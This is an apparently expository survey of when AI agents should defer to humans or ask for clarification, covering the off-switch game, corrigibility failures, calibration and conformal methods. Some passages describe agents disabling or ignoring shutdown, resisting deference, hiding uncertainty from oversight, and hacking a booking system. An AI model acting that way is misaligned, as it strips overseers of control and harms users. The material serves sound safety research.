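The left-hand side is at least as large because the human can choose the better outcome in each case, while a robot that decides alone must make one choice for all cases. Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting yields 6 − 8 = −2 on average, and switching off yields 0. Deferring yields 6 on average, because the human permits the good action and stops the bad one. The robot therefore gains from leaving the off switch enabled, even though nobody has programmed it to value obedience.

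The robot's incentive to wait comes from what the human knows about U. If the human pressed the switch at random, waiting would amount to choosing randomly between acting and switching off, so its expected result could never exceed that of the better option. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare random presses to lightning strikes, which give the robot no information about U. They note that their result is analogous to a standard theorem that free information never lowers the expected result of a rational decision.

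Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice at rate e, whether the action is good or harmful. Deferring then yields 6(1 − e) − 8e = 6 − 14e. This reaches zero near e = 0.43, and above that rate the robot does better to switch itself off. Deferring is therefore worthwhile even when the human errs often, but the tolerable error rate falls as the robot becomes more confident. The next table keeps the payoffs of +10 and −20 and varies only the chance that the action is harmful.

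| Chance of harm | Act | Defer to a perfect human | Highest human error rate at which deferring is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 5% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2.0% |
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is certain should defer to a human only if that human never errs. Refusing to defer is sometimes sensible, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. But the same reasoning would lead a robot that is certain and mistaken to ignore an adult who is right.

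Their own model of human error is more forgiving, because the human errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive to defer is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′ measures how strongly the human's willingness to permit the action rises with its value, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Greater uncertainty and a more discerning human favour deference, while a strong expectation about the outcome combined with frequent overruling counts against it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of belief and human error, and shows that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics.

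Designers can't just make a robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that learns nothing from what people tell it will propose the wrong actions. The loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes this as a trade-off between expected performance and confidence that people will be able to shut the system down.

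The game also leaves out the burden of interrupting the human. At a 1% chance of harm, deferring gains only 0.2 over acting, so if asking a question lowers the payoff by 2, an agent that accounts for this will not ask. It still has no reason to disable the off switch. In the game, bypassing the human is a single option, but a real agent can start work without asking and still stop when someone tells it to. If Summer Yue's email agent had treated her messages as evidence about what she wanted, her first "stop" should have been enough to halt it.

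### When the agent is sure and wrong

The argument for deference depends on the agent having the right kind of uncertainty. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a single programming error can remove the incentive to obey. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) In one example, an agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on a preference that only the human knows. The human tells the agent what to do, and a correctly programmed agent treats the instruction as good evidence of that preference.

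In one case in ten, however, a sign error makes the agent score the bad outcome as +54 instead of −50. The agent is still unsure what the human prefers, but the risky action now looks better whatever the preference is. The human's advice can't change the agent's choice, so it has no value to the agent. In the 5% of cases where the agent is faulty and the risky action is harmful, the human loses 50. This lowers the average result by 2.5, which is enough to turn it into a loss. A shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty agent expects to do better by ignoring it.

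Carey then tries several repairs:

- If the agent has to obey the button because of a separate, hard-coded rule, the human can order the safe action and shut down any agent that disobeys. The average result rises to 0.9. But if the agent can avoid the situation in which the button works, the losses return.
- If the agent gets a large reward for shutting down, it shuts itself down even when it is working properly, so it produces nothing.
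- If the reward for shutting down exactly matches what the agent would otherwise expect, even a tiny benefit from avoiding the button is enough to make it do so. Such a benefit might come from reusing the button's parts for something else.

The example shows that this failure is possible but doesn't establish how often it happens. If the sign error occurred in one case in a hundred, the game would have a positive average value, but the faulty agent would still ignore the button, which exists for exactly that case. Carey concludes that safe shutdown should depend on one small module that engineers can check, rather than on every part of the agent's beliefs and goals being right. For the volume request, a harness that blocks deletion could serve as that module, provided the agent has no other way to delete the data.

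Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make a related objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents it as a reply to Russell's research group at Berkeley. The agent defers because the human knows something it doesn't, so once it has learned all it can from watching people, it has no further reason to defer. If its assumptions about how people's behaviour reveals their preferences are wrong, it could end up confident in the wrong goal. An agent that foresees this might resist shutdown from the start, so that it can act on what it expects to learn.

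The figures from the off-switch game show how this could happen. Suppose the robot can disable the switch, study the evidence alone, and then decide whether to act, erring at rate d. Its average result is 6 − 14d, compared with 6 − 14e if it defers to a human who errs at rate e. The robot therefore has a reason to take the decision away from the human whenever it expects to make fewer errors. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the limitation that, in their game, the human is the robot's only source of information.

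Defenders of the approach reply that full updating is dangerous only if the agent started with a faulty model. If its initial assumptions allowed for what people want, and the evidence can identify it, the agent will end up with the right goal and nothing is lost when it stops deferring. But nobody knows how to write such assumptions for human values in general, and the critics wanted deference as protection against getting them wrong. An agent may be unsure about a detail and still be badly wrong about everything else. In the Astral Codex Ten explainer, an imaginary AI plans to cover the universe in paperclips in humans' favourite colour, and is unsure only which colour that is.

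Both sides are partly right, because uncertainty gives an agent a good reason to defer while it lasts but can't protect people from errors in the model that produces it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the disagreement as being over whether deference through uncertainty is a feature or a bug. An agent cleaning up storage is more likely to face a modest version of the model-error problem than a struggle over an off switch. If its search finds only one volume because it lacked permission to list the others, it will be sure which volume the engineer means. Under the act-or-ask rule, it will then delete that volume without asking, however large the possible loss.

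### When human feedback misleads the agent

An agent also needs a model of how people behave to infer what they want from their instructions, corrections and approvals. *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which this inference fails. A user asks an agent to book a table at a full restaurant, and the agent hacks into the booking system and replaces somebody else's reservation. The user sees only that they have a table, and approves. Training on that approval rewards the agent for an action the user would have rejected had they known about it.

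Errors of this kind are not random. Let g be the share of good actions that the human stops, and b the share of harmful ones that they permit. In the off-switch example, deferring is worth 6(1 − g) − 8b. Someone who approves everything, whether out of habit or because every proposal looks fine, has g = 0 and b = 1. Deferring to that person is worth −2, the same as acting without asking. If the agent assumes that the person makes random mistakes 5% of the time, it expects deferring to be worth 5.3 and may take each approval as strong evidence that its plan is good.

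Dragan still thinks agents should remain uncertain about what people want. For example, if people liked answers with a few emojis, a model shouldn't conclude that they would like answers with many. A model that keeps several explanations of the feedback open is less likely to make that mistake. But if the feedback is systematically biased, she says, the model will infer the wrong goal anyway.

Ten years ago, she worried that a robot told to clean a room would not realise that a house of cards was worth keeping. Current language models know this kind of thing, but she now worries that training may not build that knowledge into the goal the model pursues. Asking the model directly isn't yet reliable either. In one of her examples, a model is asked about a plan to make people falsely believe they are happy. It rejects the plan when it has to explain its answer, but accepts it when it only has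 to say yes or no.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes instead to control an agent by giving it several objectives in strict order, so that it considers its task only after satisfying the safety objectives. The paper argues that no agent that maximises a single reward can meet all five standard conditions for accepting correction in every environment where an action can permanently replace its reward with a larger one. Such an agent has an obvious reason to take that action.

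Under the act-or-ask rule, by contrast, an agent will accept any possible loss if it is sure enough that its reading is right. A strict order that puts safety before the task would prevent this. But almost every action carries some tiny risk, so the agent may never get to its task unless someone decides which risks are small enough to ignore.

### Learning when to ask if mistakes are permanent

The act-or-ask rule and the off-switch game both concern a single decision. An agent that makes thousands of decisions would be tiresome if it asked about each one, so it should ask less as it learns. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies whether an agent can do this safely when some mistakes are permanent.

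Most learning methods with mathematical guarantees work by trial and error. They assume that the agent can recover from any mistake, which isn't true of an agent that can delete the only copy of a database. An untried action could turn out very well or very badly, and an agent on its own can't tell which without trying it. In Plaut and colleagues' model, the agent can instead ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the same situation.

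The agent faces T situations in a row. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, which here means any irreparable harm, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding it is the product of these probabilities. Small risks add up quickly. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding it over 1,000 steps. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers. Its regret is the difference between the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe and its own.

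Plaut and colleagues want both total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question to approach zero as T grows. This is much stricter than the usual guarantee, which only requires average regret per step to approach zero. An agent could meet the usual guarantee while wrongly deleting 1,000 volumes in a million tasks, so long as the rate of wrong deletions kept falling toward zero on longer runs.

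Their first result is that, in the worst case, any agent that asks on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe as T grows, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. To prove this, they divide the possible situations into many sections and make the safe action in each independent of the others, so an answer about one section gives the agent no information about the rest. If there are far more sections than questions, the agent has to guess in most of them.

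Each wrong guess adds only a small risk, but the agent makes enough of them that catastrophe becomes likely. Suppose an agent faces a million situations spread over 10,000 sections and asks 1,000 questions. If the risks are as high as the proof allows, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is well under one in 10,000.

The positive result needs further conditions. One, which also holds in the negative result, is that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalisation:

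|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ K‖x − x′‖

Here μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, π(x) is what the mentor would do in situation x, and K is a constant. The left-hand side is the safety lost by using the mentor's answer for x′ in situation x, which is at most K times the distance between x and x′.

The agent also has to know in advance a family of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. For example, the mentor might delete any volume unused for more than a certain number of days. The agent doesn't know the number, but a few answers from the mentor narrow it down. Requiring a simple family rules out the worst case in the negative result, where the mentor's choices could change independently in any number of places. For some families, including the one in this example, the proof also requires some randomness in the situations the agent meets.

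Under these conditions, a fairly simple algorithm works. The agent keeps a running estimate of the mentor's policy and asks the mentor for help at random steps to improve it. Before acting, it looks for a similar situation in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take. If it finds none close enough, it asks for help. The random questions limit the number of mistakes, and the similarity check limits the harm each one can do. Both the total regret and the rate of asking then approach zero.

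*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn reward, since an agent could avoid catastrophe by doing nothing useful. It compares the total rewards of the agent and the mentor when they start in the same place and act separately. Some earlier work compared them only in the situations that the agent reached. By that measure, an agent that has already caused an irreversible catastrophe can still score perfectly, because none of its remaining choices would do better. The new algorithm lets an agent that is never reset earn nearly as much as the mentor on average, while asking for help less and less often.

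The result describes what happens over very long runs, and the rate of asking can fall extremely slowly. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the upper bound on that rate shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)). To halve the bound, the agent needs a run 16 times as long when n is 1, and about four million times as long when n is 10. Describing a company's servers might take many more than ten numbers. A real agent could do better than the bound, especially if it started with records of past decisions, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

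Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It takes a lot of computation and assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant about its situation. The guarantee only compares the agent with its mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor may learn to be about as careless. The mentor also has to be available whenever the agent asks, which rules out many overnight runs.

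The agent must also measure perfectly how similar two situations are. Two volumes might have the same size, age and format, and the only difference might be that one holds customers' records. An agent that treats them as similar will apply what it learned about one to the other, with no sign that anything is wrong.

Recognising an unfamiliar situation has proved hard even in simple video games. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) tested agents that could ask an expert for help. In one of the games, CoinRun, the agent has to reach a coin. During training the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent can't tell whether its goal is to reach the coin or the end. When the coin was somewhere else, sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations worked poorly. A simple rule did better: ask for help after spending too long on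 a level. That rule would be little use to an agent that can delete a volume in its first minute, because it could do the damage before the rule told it to ask.

These papers are part of Plaut's wider research programme, which assumes that training can't prepare agents for every situation they will meet, any more than a designer can list every breakable object in a room. Constant supervision takes too many people, so Plaut wants agents to detect unfamiliar situations themselves and then ask for help or take a safe fallback action. Plaut proposes this as part of training, not as a way to later catch an agent that is pursuing its own aims, since such an agent could hide its uncertainty to avoid oversight.

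A more basic problem with applying the theorems to unclear instructions is that they assume the mentor's choice depends only on the situation the agent can see. Two engineers can type the same request on identical systems and want different volumes deleted. Even if the agent has seen a hundred requests to clean up an old volume and the next one looks familiar, it still has to notice that two volumes fit the description and consider how much harm deleting the wrong one would do.

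## Calibration: when an agent's confidence can be trusted

An agent deciding whether to ask a question or guess needs a good estimate of how likely its guess is to be wrong. Even if it notices that two volumes fit the engineer's description, it may decide badly if it is 99% confident in its choice when such choices are right only 80% of the time. A calibrated agent's confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the choices it makes with 80% confidence are right.

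Researchers usually measure departures from this with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort a system's answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, and N is the total. Suppose an agent handles 100 clean-up requests with these results:

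| Confidence | Requests | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |
| 75% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 5 points |
| 55% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 5 points |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.10, so the agent's confidence is off by 10 percentage points on average. This average doesn't show that the agent is overconfident in the top two groups and underconfident in the last. It also depends on how testers choose the groups. Lin, Lan and colleagues warn in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) that changing the number or width of the groups can change which method looks best.

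How much an error of this size matters depends on the stakes. In the earlier example, an agent with a recent snapshot should act without asking only if it is more than 87% sure. The agent in the table would act on the requests in its 95% group, but it should have asked, because its real accuracy there is 80%. Without a backup, the threshold was 99.8%, so the same agent would ask about every request and its overconfidence would do no harm.

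### Calibrated but uninformative

A system can have an ECE of zero and still be no help in deciding when to ask. Suppose half of the requests are clear and the agent always gets them right, while the other half fit two volumes and it guesses right half the time. Its overall accuracy is 75%. Compare two ways it could report its confidence:

| | Clear requests | Unclear requests | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
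|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reports 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Reports the true chance | 100% | 50% | 0 | 0.13 | 0.83 |

Both are perfectly calibrated. But an agent that always reports 75% has to treat all requests alike, so it will either ask about all of them or guess on all of them.

The other two measures, the Brier score and AUROC, show the difference. The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for a system whose confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But AUROC doesn't measure calibration, so a system that reported 99% for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one would have a perfect AUROC.

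On real tasks, testers see only one outcome per case, so they can't check whether a model's estimate of 75% was correct for that case. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by simulating peer review, company defaults and audits for leaked information, with rules that fix the exact probability of each outcome. For example, one memo describes a healthcare company whose true chance of default is 12.3%. The researchers gave 16 models 25 example memos with known outcomes, then compared the models' probabilities for new memos with the true ones. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest on peer review, and Sonnet 5.5 came closest on the other two simulations.

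Dai and colleagues also found that a common estimate of calibration error across subgroups was above zero even for the true probabilities, because a finite sample of outcomes is noisy. A small measured error is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration. Their models had labelled examples to learn from, but an agent rarely has 25 past requests from the same engineer, each labelled with the intended volume.

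### Where the confidence comes from

Researchers have three main ways to get a confidence figure from a language model. The most direct uses the probabilities the model assigns to each token, the words and word fragments that make up its output. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole output. But long outputs get low probabilities simply because they are long, and a model spreads its probability over different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". Many commercial services also don't reveal these probabilities.

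Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, deals with the problem of wording. The method samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how spread out the groups are:

H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

Here p_k is the share of samples in group k. Suppose an agent drafts ten plans for the volume request, each worded differently. Eight delete the staging volume and two delete the production volume. Treating each wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of 3.3 bits, the highest possible for ten samples. Grouping the plans by meaning gives 0.72 bits, which reflects only the disagreement over which volume to delete.

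Grouping is harder for actions than for answers. Lin and colleagues point out that whether two actions are equivalent depends on their consequences as well as their meaning. For instance, two commands might delete the same volume, but one might also remove its snapshots. Sampling also takes a lot of compute, because ten samples at each of 50 steps means 500 calls to the model.

The easiest way to gauge a model's confidence is to ask it for a number. Lin and colleagues report that a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues found large models to be roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but also found that training on human feedback could make them overconfident.

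All three methods do worse when questions are unclear. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, tested 16 methods on five models. They wrote 539 questions in three versions: one with a single right answer, one with several right answers, and one with too little detail to answer without asking for more. In the scores below, 1 means a method ranks the model's good and bad responses as well as possible, and 0 means it does no better than chance. For the underspecified version, only asking for clarification counted as a good response.

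| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with underspecified questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

Goloburda and colleagues conclude that the two complications cause opposite errors in the methods. If a user asks for any animal that lives in the desert, a model's samples will differ even though every answer is fine. If a question leaves out a crucial detail, a model may interpret it the same way every time, so its samples will agree even though it should have asked for the detail. Likewise, an agent could draft ten different names for a report, where the choice hardly matters, but pick the same volume all ten times, where the choice matters a great deal. The study tested older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, on answering questions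 rather than carrying out tasks.

### Whether an action will work and whether the user wants it

An agent's confidence can refer to different things. An agent about to delete a volume might be 99% sure that the command will work and 80% sure that this is the volume the engineer meant. If the two are independent, the chance that the engineer gets what they want is 0.99 × 0.80, or about 79%, and the agent should ask the engineer about the volume. An agent that is 80% sure of the command and 99% sure of the volume has the same 79% chance of success, but it should instead check its permissions or try the command on a copy.

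These two doubts are the two terms in Kirchhof and colleagues' formula. The older split into epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is a poor substitute, partly because researchers have had trouble measuring the two separately. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Mucsányi and colleagues in which estimates of the two kinds had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999, meaning that both estimates put cases in much the same order.

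### Separate scores for the action and the request

In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) asked agents to rate their uncertainty about the request at each step, then choose an action and state their confidence in it. A request uncertainty of 0 means that the goal has exactly one correct interpretation, 0.5 that the user probably has a preference they didn't state, and 1 that critical details are missing. If the rating is 0.5 or more, the agent must ask for clarification instead of acting.

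To test this, Matsnev removed details from half of the tasks in two existing benchmarks. In WebShop, where agents shop in a simulated store, a request for a black leather item might no longer mention the color or material. In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, "put a mug on the desk" might become "put a mug somewhere". An agent that asked about an incomplete task received the full version and carried on. Five models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-v3.2, each attempted about 100 tasks per benchmark and method.

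The two baseline methods used a single confidence score. One discarded the score after each step, and the other kept it in the agent's history along with an explanation. Agents using these methods could also ask for clarification. The results below are averages over the five models. F1 combines the share of an agent's questions that were about incomplete tasks with the share of incomplete tasks it asked about. Accuracy is the share of all tasks on which the agent correctly chose whether to ask. The last column, which the paper doesn't report, shows what an agent would score by asking on every task.

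| Benchmark and measure | One score, discarded | One score, kept | Two scores | Always asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, F1 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| WebShop, accuracy | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| ALFWorld, F1 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| ALFWorld, accuracy | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

Two scores clearly worked better than one. But on WebShop they separated incomplete requests from complete ones no better than chance, and only one of the five models, GLM-4.7, had a higher F1 than an agent that always asks. The baselines did worse than chance there, with agents asking more often about complete requests than about incomplete ones. Perhaps agents got stuck and asked because a detailed request was harder to match with a product, while almost anything in the store satisfied a vague one. On ALFWorld the two scores did better than chance. GPT-5.1 asked about only 48% of the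 incomplete tasks, but 94% of its questions were justified.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from having two scores. The new prompt included instructions to "be meticulous" and to consider whether a real user would be satisfied with any valid option, while the baseline prompts included only an instruction to seek clarification if the goal was ambiguous or lacked key details. A baseline with the more insistent wording and a single score would have separated the two effects.

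The request score itself needs calibrating. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 on ALFWorld improved DeepSeek's F1 from 0.72 to 0.88 but cut GPT-5.1's from 0.64 to 0.07. A score of 0.6 evidently means something different for each model, so a developer can't reuse one model's threshold for another.

Confidence in actions was far too high. GPT-5.1's expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.24 to 0.66, depending on the method and benchmark, and its confidence exceeded its success rate in every case. Matsnev suggests that agents tend to justify an action once they have chosen it. The comparison may exaggerate the problem, though, because the prompt doesn't specify what "your confidence level" refers to. An agent might reasonably give its confidence in the next click, while the test compares that answer with the success of the whole task.

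Matsnev also argues that the extra scoring distracts agents from the task. Average success fell from 28.6% with the simplest method to 27.0% with two scores, which could be chance because agents attempted each task only once. But GPT-5.1's success rate on REAL, a benchmark of realistic websites, fell much more, from 32.1% to 19.2%.

### Confidence over a whole trajectory

An agent can't work out how confident to be in a whole task from its confidence in each step alone. Lin and colleagues prove this with a coin example. Suppose a task has two steps, and both succeed if the coin lands heads and fail otherwise. An agent that gives each step a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 25%, but the task succeeds half the time. If instead the first step needs heads and the second needs tails, the agent is still calibrated on each step, but the task never succeeds.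 The volume request resembles the first case because copying a volume to an archive and then deleting the original both depend on the same guess about which volume the engineer meant.

Researchers therefore also test whether an agent's confidence partway through a task predicts the final outcome. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, the January 2026 paper behind Matsnev's second baseline, compares three ways to reduce the confidence scores from each step to one figure: the last score, the average or the minimum. For scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9, these give 0.9, 0.78 and 0.4. The minimum makes most sense when one bad step can ruin the whole task. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) instead uses the token probabilities from every step, on the grounds that the final action alone leaves out most of what happened.

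How an agent's confidence scores are combined can matter more than the scores themselves. When Matsnev multiplied GPT-5.1's scores together, the result separated successful from failed ALFWorld runs with AUROCs between 0.90 and 0.96. Replacing the scores with 1 divided by the number of steps raised the AUROCs to between 0.96 and 0.99. Failed runs were longer, so high AUROCs were possible without any information about the agent's confidence.

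Lin and colleagues found much the same in tests of four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence late in the runs. Suppose an agent always gives itself a 70% chance of success, but 80% of the runs that reach step 5 succeed and 60% of those that reach step 40 do. If the average includes equal numbers of readings from the two steps, the agent looks perfectly calibrated, although it is overconfident by 10 percentage points at step 40. Lin and colleagues recommend measuring calibration separately at each checkpoint. This matters for irreversible actions because an agent may reach its most dangerous command near the end of a run.

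Training may improve calibration. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (October 2026) proposed rewarding an agent at every step according to how well its confidence predicts the final result. The reward uses a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score for reporting the true probability. For example, under the Brier score, which is one such rule, if a task has a 70% chance of success, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.25 for reporting 0.9. The paper reports that this training can turn a weak agent's confidence into a reliable early sign of success or failure.

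Such an agent learns to predict whatever the training tasks count as success. If those tasks come with complete instructions, the agent practices judging whether it can do a task, but not whether it has understood what someone wanted. It could become very well calibrated on those tasks and still be confidently wrong about which storage volume a user wants deleted.

### A threshold with a guarantee

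Conformal prediction, an older statistical method, doesn't need the confidence scores to be calibrated. It uses scores from past tasks to set a threshold that keeps the error rate below a chosen level. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses it in a system called KnowNo to decide when a robot should ask a person for help. In one example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter.

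KnowNo first has a language model write four different options for the next step and adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then picks one by its letter, and the probability it gives each letter is that option's score. Because every answer is a single letter, differences in length and wording no longer distort the scores. The rest of the procedure has four steps:

1. Collect N example tasks and have a person mark the correct option in each. For each task, compute κ = 1 − f, where f is the score the model gave the correct option.
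2. Choose an acceptable error rate ε. Sort the values of κ from smallest to largest and take the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call it q.
3. In a new task, keep every option with a score of at least 1 − q.
4. If exactly one option remains, carry it out. Otherwise, ask the person.

Suppose a developer has 19 example requests and accepts an error rate of 10%. Then (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, so q is the second-largest κ, and the threshold is the second-lowest score that a correct option received. Say this was 0.20. Leaving out the fifth option for simplicity, the agent might score the volume request like this:

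| Option | No labels | db-4 labelled "production" |
|---|---|---|
| Delete db-7 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Delete db-4 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Archive both | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Shrink db-7 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Without labels, two options score at least 0.20, so the agent asks which volume to delete. Adding the label leaves only one option scoring that high, so the agent goes ahead with the deletion without asking.

The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If the new request is the same sort of request as the 19 examples, the score of its correct option is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 scores. The agent drops the correct option only if its score ranks lowest or second-lowest, which has a 2 in 20, or 10%, chance of happening.

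Bad confidence scores don't break the guarantee, but they make the system ask for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced their usual model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last two answer options, the system asked for help in 86% of trials instead of 67%. It still chose a correct plan 87% of the time, against a target of 85%.

KnowNo also directly addresses what the user wants, because a person marks the option they intended in each example. Its threshold therefore reflects how well the model guesses intentions, whereas a confidence score trained on task success may reflect only how well the model carries them out.

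### Tasks with several steps

Applying the procedure separately at each step would not protect a whole task, because even small error rates add up over many steps. The counting argument also fails, because each situation depends on the agent's earlier actions, so later steps are no longer random draws from the same source as the examples.

Ren and colleagues solve this by treating each whole sequence of steps as one example. Its score is the lowest score the correct option received at any step, so a sequence with step scores of 0.9, 0.35 and 0.7 gets 0.35. They set the threshold from these sequence scores and apply it at every step. If the correct sequence scores above the threshold, so does the correct option at each step, and the agent either carries it out or offers it to the person as a choice. The error rate then applies to the whole task.

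In one test, a robot arm used KnowNo to decide when to ask for help as it sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, only some of which it knew. With a target success rate of 75%, the robot completed 74% of its tasks, compared with 38% when it never asked. A simpler method kept adding the highest-scoring options until their probabilities reached a set total. At the same rate of correct plans, it asked for help at 72% of steps, while KnowNo asked at 58%. But KnowNo still needed help at least once in 92% of its trials, so a robot that guesses poorly can have a guaranteed success rate and still depend on people.

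### When the guarantee fails

The counting argument requires new tasks to resemble the examples, a condition that statisticians call exchangeability. Suppose a developer sets the threshold on servers where most volumes have clear labels, then uses the agent on older servers where few do. The correct option may now score below the 0.20 threshold in 40% of requests, and the agent will drop it each time without warning. A new version of the model, a different set of tools or a team that means something else by "old" could have the same effect.

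The guarantee is also an average over all tasks. If 5% of an agent's tasks involve production data, the agent could choose wrongly in every one of them and still meet a 10% error target. A much lower target is possible but requires more examples. Matching the 99.8% confidence needed to delete a volume without a backup takes at least 499, and with only 499 the threshold is the lowest score that any correct option received. A single example in which the model gave the correct option almost no probability would then make the agent ask nearly every time.

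Ren and colleagues acknowledge two further conditions. The person must answer correctly, and the text given to the model must describe everything relevant in the environment. That last condition fails when an agent lacks permission to list the second volume.

### Extensions to language-model agents

Newer work adapts the method to other decisions. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) is about small models that run on a user's device and can hand individual steps to a larger model in the cloud. It considers signals such as token probabilities, whether a tool call is formatted correctly, and whether repeated samples choose the same tool. It also describes related work that sets a threshold to limit how often a system picks only unsuitable models for a job. Handing over a step may help when the small model lacks skill, but not when the user has left out a detail that neither model can look up.

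*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) targets a guarantee on the chance that an answer is correct when the model gives one. Anyone relying on an answer needs to know this chance. Earlier work instead limited the chance that a model both answers and is wrong. By that measure, a model that answers 10% of questions and gets half of those wrong has an error rate of only 5%.

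*Do I Need the Cloud?* also explains conformal risk control, which limits the average loss instead of the number of errors, as long as the loss never rises when the system becomes more cautious. A developer could use it to count deleting a production volume as a thousand times worse than misnaming a report. The threshold would then depend on both the chance of a wrong guess and the damage it does, as the act-or-ask rule requires. But the examples would have to include enough requests involving production volumes to show how often the agent gets them wrong, and most companies have few on record.

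## Clarification: finding the gap and asking about it

When a method such as KnowNo leaves an agent with more than one option, the agent has to seek clarification, which means asking the user for missing information or permission instead of acting on a guess. This takes four steps. In the volume request, the agent has to notice that two volumes fit the description, choose a question that would tell them apart, ask the engineer, and act correctly on the reply. If an agent succeeds at each step 80% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes all four only 41% of the time.

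### What a missing detail costs

LHAW, the benchmark that Pu and colleagues built at the data company Scale AI, measures how much agents lose when a detail is missing and how much they regain by asking. It starts from tasks with complete instructions. A language model splits each instruction into small pieces, such as a file name or a date range, and gives each piece two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is how badly the task would go wrong with the wrong value, and guessability is how easily an agent could work out the right one. Together they determine which pieces are most worth removing:

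priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

An agent can't guess what the user wants to call an output file, so the output file's name scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. It might find the name of an input file by listing a folder, so the input file's name scores 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

The model then deletes one or two pieces and tidies up the sentence. For example, an instruction to make a spreadsheet's header cells sky blue becomes an instruction to change their background colour.

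A model can be wrong when it judges that a detail matters, so Pu and colleagues ran agents on each shortened instruction several times and sorted the instructions by the results. The final set has 285 instructions: 100 each from MCP-Atlas and SWE-Bench Pro, and 85 from TheAgentCompany.

| Class | Result of repeated runs | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | Every run failed | 121 |
| Divergent | Some runs succeeded, and the end states differed | 94 |
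| Benign | Every run succeeded | 70 |

They discarded cases where the deletion created a different but complete task. For instance, "Find all users aged 18 to 34" might become "find all users", which leaves an agent with nothing to ask about.

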